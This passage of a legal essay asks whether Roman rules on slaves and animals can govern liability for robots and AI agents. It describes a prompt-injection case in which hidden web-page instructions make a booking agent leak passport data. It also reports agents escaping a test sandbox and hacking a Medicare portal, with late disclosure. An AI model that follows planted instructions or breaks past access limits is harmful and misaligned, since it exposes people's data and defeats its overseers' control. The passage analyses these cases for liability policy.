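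The Romans had good reason to treat a slave's debts separately from the injuries he caused. A merchant chose to sell to a slave and could ask for cash if he doubted that the slave's fund would cover the debt, whereas a person injured by a slave in the street had made no such choice. Katz's register has the same limitation, because a pedestrian hit by a robot would not have checked its fund beforehand. Katz's proposed exceptions suggest that he too was reluctant to limit liability for at least some deaths and injuries, and Pagallo goes further.

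Still, the convention is a better model for a cap than noxal surrender. A heavier aircraft can do more damage, so its operator faces a higher limit. Noxal surrender ties the cap to the value of the animal, but an ox's value is a poor guide to how much harm it can do, and the same is true of a cheap robot. A legislature that adopted Pagallo's proposal could set the fund according to the danger. The proposal's success would then depend on the size of the fund, which Roman law does not help to determine.

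### Agents without personhood

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, which would have to make good any damage they caused. Eight months later Saudi Arabia announced that it had given citizenship to Sophia, a humanoid robot. In *Vital, Sophia, and Co*, Pagallo (2018) responded that scholars and policymakers often confuse legal personhood with legal agenthood. An agent in this sense can create rights and obligations for others without having rights of its own. He urged lawmakers to take seriously new forms of accountability for robots in contracts and business, but rejected full legal personhood for the foreseeable future.

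The Roman slave was an agent without personhood. He could bind his master up to the value of the *peculium*, yet the law classed him as a thing. A digital *peculium* likewise needs only a rule about which assets creditors can reach. Calling the machine a person adds nothing to that rule and may suggest that it has a claim to other rights.

The *peculium* was also only one of several arrangements. Heine and Quintavalla (2024), in *Bridging the accountability gap of artificial intelligence*, stress that Roman law had many coexisting remedies, which balanced the interests of masters against those of people who dealt with their slaves. A master owed the whole debt if he had authorised the particular contract, or if he had put the slave in charge of a shop or a ship and the contract fell within that job. If he merely knew that the slave was trading with the *peculium*, he was not liable in full,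 but he had to share the trading stock with the other creditors in proportion to their claims.

In the earlier example, suppose the whole fund of 1,000 is trading stock. The slave owes 300 to his master and 500 to each of the two merchants, or 1,300 in total. Each creditor recovers about 77 per cent of what he is owed, so the master gets about 231 and each merchant about 385. Under the ordinary action on the *peculium*, the master would have kept his full 300 and the merchant who sued second would have received only 200.

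These other remedies weaken the Roman case for a digital *peculium*. A bank that installs a program to trade bonds for it is very much like a master who put a slave in charge of a shop, and that master owed the full debt. Roman law gives better support for limiting the bank's liability when the program makes a contract outside the job the bank gave it. This is roughly Katz's case of the program that runs amok, but his scheme would limit the owner's liability for every contract the program made.

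Joel Leibo and colleagues take a position close to Pagallo's in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), though they are more willing to use the word "person". They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can separate. For instance, a legal system might let others contract with an AI system and sanction it without first settling whether it is conscious.

### The objection to slave law as a model

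The most obvious objection to this borrowing is moral, because the *peculium* belonged to an institution in which one person owned another and could beat or kill him. Katz himself notes that, for the early period, it makes no sense to ask what punishments the law set for slaves, since the owner could do as he pleased. Treating such rules as clever commercial design means looking at slavery from the master's side. The objection is even stronger for American law. In a book extract published by Fortune (2015), Jerry Kaplan imagines a judge who cannot find anyone to hold liable for a robot's unforeseeable accident and turns to the slave codes of the American states before the Civil War for a precedent.

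Writers who borrow from Roman slave law reply that slavery wronged human beings, and machines are not human. This is what Wein meant by "without moral qualm". He pointed out that slaves shared a common humanity with everyone else, while machines have no human component. Katz similarly assumes that software agents are things. On this view, the Roman rules worth copying are those that divided losses between masters and the people who dealt with their slaves, and a modern law could use them without endorsing slavery.

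This reply is convincing for the *peculium*. Roman fathers gave the same kind of fund to sons who were free citizens but could not own property while their fathers lived. Creditors could sue the father on it in the same way, so the device never depended on slavery. Katz also compares it to the limited company, which has no connection with slavery and could be used to explain the idea to a legislature just as well.

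But the reply holds only if machines have no interests of their own. If some future machine could suffer, a law that classed it as a thing and let its owner hand it to an angry victim would repeat part of what was wrong with slavery. By Justinian's time the Romans had come to think it cruel to surrender a child, but masters could still surrender their slaves.

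## Testing the Roman rules on autonomous machines

The case for applying the Roman rules to autonomous machines rests on five premises:

1. An autonomous machine acts on its own but cannot be at fault.
2. Its owner benefits from it and should therefore bear the risk.
3. The victim can find an owner to sue.
4. Handing over the machine gives the victim something of value.
5. A cap at the machine's value is fair and still keeps owners careful.

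The first three support making the owner pay even when he is not at fault, while the last two support letting him surrender the machine instead of paying. The last two could fail without affecting the others. South African law, for instance, holds dog owners liable but no longer lets them surrender the dog.

### Acting "against nature"

A machine fits Ulpian's description of an animal fairly well, since it can choose its own actions and the law does not treat it as capable of wrongdoing. But people built it and decided where to use it, so a careless person may be behind most of the harm. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, argue that published incidents have made it foreseeable that software agents will exceed their instructions, even if nobody can predict what a particular agent will do. On their view, a responsible director could not deploy such an agent without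 limiting its authority and keeping the power to revoke it. They cite a 2024 Canadian case that Air Canada lost after arguing that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

If they are right, fewer accidents happen without human fault, but the victim still has to prove the fault. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, show how hard that can be. In their example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent starts several other agents, which copy large amounts of protected material. The user and the developer can both say that they did not foresee the copying. Mukherjee and Chang would have courts examine the agent's goals, its ability to predict consequences and its safety features as evidence of what the people behind it chose. That would help a victim who can get the evidence, but under a rule like the *actio de pauperie* he would not need that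 evidence.

Such a rule needs a machine version of *contra naturam*. A court could ask whether the machine departed from the normal behavior of its model. If a delivery robot drives into a pedestrian and others of its model would have stopped, its owner is liable. But if every robot of that model fails to detect people in wheelchairs, a robot that hits a wheelchair user is behaving normally for its model, and its owner would not be liable. Under this test, owners escape liability when a flaw is most widespread, and copies of the same program usually share flaws. A court could instead compare the robot with delivery robots in general, as medieval commentators compared a kicking horse with other horses, but a new kind of machine has no such comparison group.

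The owner could instead be liable for any harm that has no outside cause, which is close to Klausberger's reading of the Roman rule. This would cover the wheelchair case, but it is hard to decide what counts as an outside cause, because an agent does almost nothing without some input. The jurists excused an owner when his horse kicked because someone hit it, but not when it kicked because someone patted it.

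Suppose a stranger hides instructions in a web page. A travel firm's AI agent reads the page while booking a hotel, follows the instructions and sends the stranger a customer's passport details. The agent resembles the goaded horse, so under the Roman rule the stranger, not the firm, should pay. But any horse may kick when someone wounds it, whereas a well-made agent should not follow instructions it finds in a web page. The stranger is also likely to be anonymous, which would leave the customer without compensation.

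A court could ask whether the planted text would have misled a reasonably secure agent. If a crude trick was enough, the trick is more like patting an animal than hitting it, and the firm should pay. But the victim would then need expert evidence about the agent's design, and a main attraction of liability without fault was that victims would not need such evidence. It would be simpler to make the firm pay in every case and let it pursue the stranger. This rule goes further than Roman law did, but it would suit machines better.

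### Benefit and control

The owner of a Roman ox benefited from its work and decided where it worked and who drove it. Nobody had designed the ox, so there was no manufacturer to sue. A robot's maker also profits from it and can often update it after the sale. Benefit, as a ground for liability, therefore applies to both maker and owner, while the power to prevent harm often applies more strongly to the maker.

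The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union strengthened claims against manufacturers in *Liability for defective products* (2024), known as the revised Product Liability Directive. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. According to the European Parliament's summary, it treats software as a product and covers only products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. The developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. In deciding whether a product is defective, a court must consider its ability to keep learning after the sale, so a manufacturer cannot escape liability just by showing that the robot behaved well when it left the factory. The directive can also cover the wheelchair case, since a flaw that every copy shares can still be a defect.

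This reduces the need for owner liability but does not remove it. The victim must show that the product lacked the safety people are entitled to expect, and even a robot that meets this standard will occasionally knock someone over. The directive also compensates only natural persons, and only for some kinds of loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that a company selling an agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people but not for lost money. Its example is JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses caused by its AI agent.

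A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have helped victims who had to prove fault by letting courts request evidence from AI providers and, under certain conditions, presume causation (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*). In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would probably drop the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement" among member states (Verfassungsblog, *Anatomy of a Fall*, 2025). The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* page dates the official withdrawal to October 2025.

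A year later the Parliament was still arguing about it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members called for new liability rules. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, answered that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. But the Act mainly sets safety duties for companies and does not give victims a claim for compensation.

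Neither directive was meant to make a careful owner pay. There is a reasonable case for making the owner pay, because he chose to use the machine and the victim can usually identify him more easily than the company that wrote the faulty code. If the machine was defective, the owner should then be able to recover the money from the maker, much as the Roman buyer of a slave subject to a noxal claim could recover from the seller.

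### Who owns an agent?

A household robot normally has one owner. The travel firm's agent is a harder case, because an AI company developed the model and keeps it on its own servers, the firm built the booking service, and a customer tells the agent where he wants to go. The *actio de pauperie* applied only to owners, so the AI company would be liable under it and the travel firm, like someone who had hired a mule, would not. Yet the firm decides which accounts the agent can open, and it can switch the agent off.

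The customer has much less control. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, considers a user who tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform from a $100,000 investment. The instruction leaves nearly every choice of method to the agent. A user should be liable for a careless or unlawful instruction, but it would be harsh to make him liable for everything the agent does in response to an ordinary one.

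Keeper liability, as in the *edictum de feris*, therefore fits the travel firm better than liability based on ownership. To keep the AI company liable too, the law could let the victim sue either company for the full amount, as a Roman victim could sue any one of an animal's co-owners. The companies could divide the loss between themselves by contract. The victim would still have to identify the companies. Blycha and colleagues note that current technical protocols can confirm that an agent exists and had permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it.

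Copying causes a further problem because the rule that liability follows the body (*noxa caput sequitur*) assumes there is only one body. Suppose 10,000 firms run copies of the same model and one copy leaks a customer's files. That copy may shut down a minute later, when its task ends. If the copy is the body, the shutdown could end the claim, since a Roman claim lapsed if the animal died before joinder of issue. A firm could then escape most claims just by letting its agents finish their work. If the model is the body, all 10,000 firms could be liable for a leak by one firm's copy.

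The better rule for software would place liability on whoever was running the copy when it did the harm, even if the copy no longer exists. Brandi Cordasco Salmena believes Roman law had a similar rule for animals. The software rule should also cover any further agents the copy starts, much as a Roman master owned the slaves in his slave's *peculium*.

An agent can also escape, as the bear did. According to Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that one of its agents had broken out of a closed testing environment, gained internet access and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If escape ended liability, as it did for the bear's owner under the *actio de pauperie*, the developers with the weakest containment would benefit most. Whoever was running the agent should stay liable after it escapes, including for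 copies it makes of itself elsewhere.

### The Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian government body, the agent turned to a Medicare statistics portal run by another, Services Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent hacked into the portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later told Services Australia that the agent had read program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. The company said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient-level records.

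OpenAI should clearly answer for the agent, since it developed the model and was running it. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says that the access happened during internal training and evaluation. Nothing in the published account suggests that an outsider misled the agent, so OpenAI would be liable under the test of outside cause. The test of normal behavior gives a less certain answer, because an agent without safeguards may normally look for a way in. The *edictum de feris* is a closer parallel than the *actio de pauperie*, since OpenAI was keeping a dangerous agent where it could reach the public.

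The case is hard because Services Australia did not know it was a victim. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review covering "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. A farmer could usually see the ox that had trampled his crops, but Services Australia learned about the agent from the company that ran it.

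Strict liability could even make this worse, because a company that must pay for every incident has a reason to keep quiet about those that nobody else has noticed. Strict liability therefore needs to be combined with a duty to report. Australia plans a regulator that could penalise AI companies for failing to notify the government quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A government review also suggested a new offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by their models. Unlike the Roman action, the offence would depend on fault.

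The EU's revised directive would not have helped in a case like this, because Services Australia is not a natural person and an agent in internal training is not a product on the market. Stanciuc reports that Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of the European Parliament, wants a liability act that covers testing and development. In the United States, California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over several alleged cyberattacks involving its agents and models. Blycha and colleagues say the central allegation is one of fault, that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards.

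### What a surrendered machine is worth

Suppose a household robot worth 20,000 starts a fire that causes 500,000 in damage. If the owner can surrender the robot instead of paying damages, the victim recovers only 4 per cent of his loss, and to get even that in money he has to find a buyer for a robot that has started a fire. If the robot depends on the maker's online service, the victim may also need a subscription to use it.

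Surrendering software is worth even less. An owner who surrendered an ox lost it, but a firm that surrenders one copy of its agent can make another at almost no cost. In the Medicare case, OpenAI could have given Services Australia a copy of an agent that was good at breaking into government websites, and kept the original. The law could instead require the firm to give up every copy and all its rights in the model. For a leading developer these might be worth billions, so it would pay the 500,000.

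A regulator can take a dangerous robot out of use, and a court can order its owner to disclose relevant recordings that may help the victim prove a claim against the maker. A defender of surrender could say that it provides both of these benefits, which money would not, but it also gives a stranger everything the robot has recorded in the owner's home.

The arrest of ships is a better model. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo and colleagues imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it does harm, there is nobody to sue. When a shipowner is absent, maritime law lets a court seize the ship and sell it to pay the claim. Leibo and colleagues suggest that courts could similarly seize an agent's capital or "arrest" its software. Seizing the capital would cover the claim if the agent had enough. Arresting the software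 might prevent further harm if the court could reach every copy, but it would raise little money unless someone wanted to buy the program.

### The cap and the owner's precautions

Suppose the robot's owner can spend 1,000 on a precaution that removes a 1 per cent risk of the fire. The precaution saves 5,000 in expected harm, well over its cost. But if the owner can surrender the robot, he stands to lose only 20,000 in a fire, so the precaution reduces his expected loss by just 200, and he will skip it if he thinks only of money.

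A precaution that costs *c* and lowers the probability of harm *D* by *p* is worth taking if *c* is less than *pD*. An owner whose loss is capped at *V* takes it only if *c* is less than *pV*. In this example, he would buy the precaution only if the cap were above 100,000, five times the robot's value.

But skipping such a cheap precaution is careless, and a Roman owner could not use surrender to escape a claim for his own carelessness. Let *q* be the probability that the victim can prove the carelessness and recover in full. Skipping the precaution then costs the owner, on average, 1 per cent of 500,000*q* + 20,000(1 − *q*), which is 200 + 4,800*q*. This is more than 1,000 if *q* is greater than one in six. So the cap need not make owners careless, as long as victims can prove carelessness often enough.

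That may be difficult with machines, because much of the evidence is in settings and logs that the owner or developer controls. The withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have made such evidence easier to get.

If a software flaw makes a 20,000 robot cause 500,000 in damage, surrendering the robot would leave the victim with 480,000 of the loss. Charging the buyer the full amount seems harsh when he could not have found the flaw, but the victim had even less chance of finding it. Insurance or a claim against the maker would protect the buyer without leaving the victim with that loss.

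The table compares surrender with uncapped keeper liability and with compulsory insurance that covers the full 500,000. It covers only cases where the victim cannot prove carelessness, and it leaves out the insurer's administrative costs.

| Rule | What the 1,000 precaution saves the owner, on average | Does he take it? | What the victim receives after a fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrender of the robot | 200 | No | A robot worth at most 20,000 |
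| Uncapped liability, owner can pay | 5,000 | Yes | 500,000 |
| Uncapped liability, owner has only 50,000 | 500 | No | 50,000 |
| Compulsory insurance, premium reflects the precaution | 5,000 | Yes | 500,000 |
| Compulsory insurance, same premium for everyone | 0 | No | 500,000 |

Uncapped liability works well for a company with large assets. A household with 50,000 in assets cannot lose more than that, so its liability is capped in practice. Compulsory insurance compensates the victim in both cases, but it encourages care only if the insurer can check that the owner has taken precautions and charge him less for doing so.

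Blycha and colleagues note that it is still an open legal question whether those who deploy agents should be strictly liable. They warn that without a practical way to manage and insure the risk, strict liability would discourage people from using agents at all. Insurers have long records of car accidents and house fires, but they would have to set the first premiums for a new kind of agent largely by guesswork.
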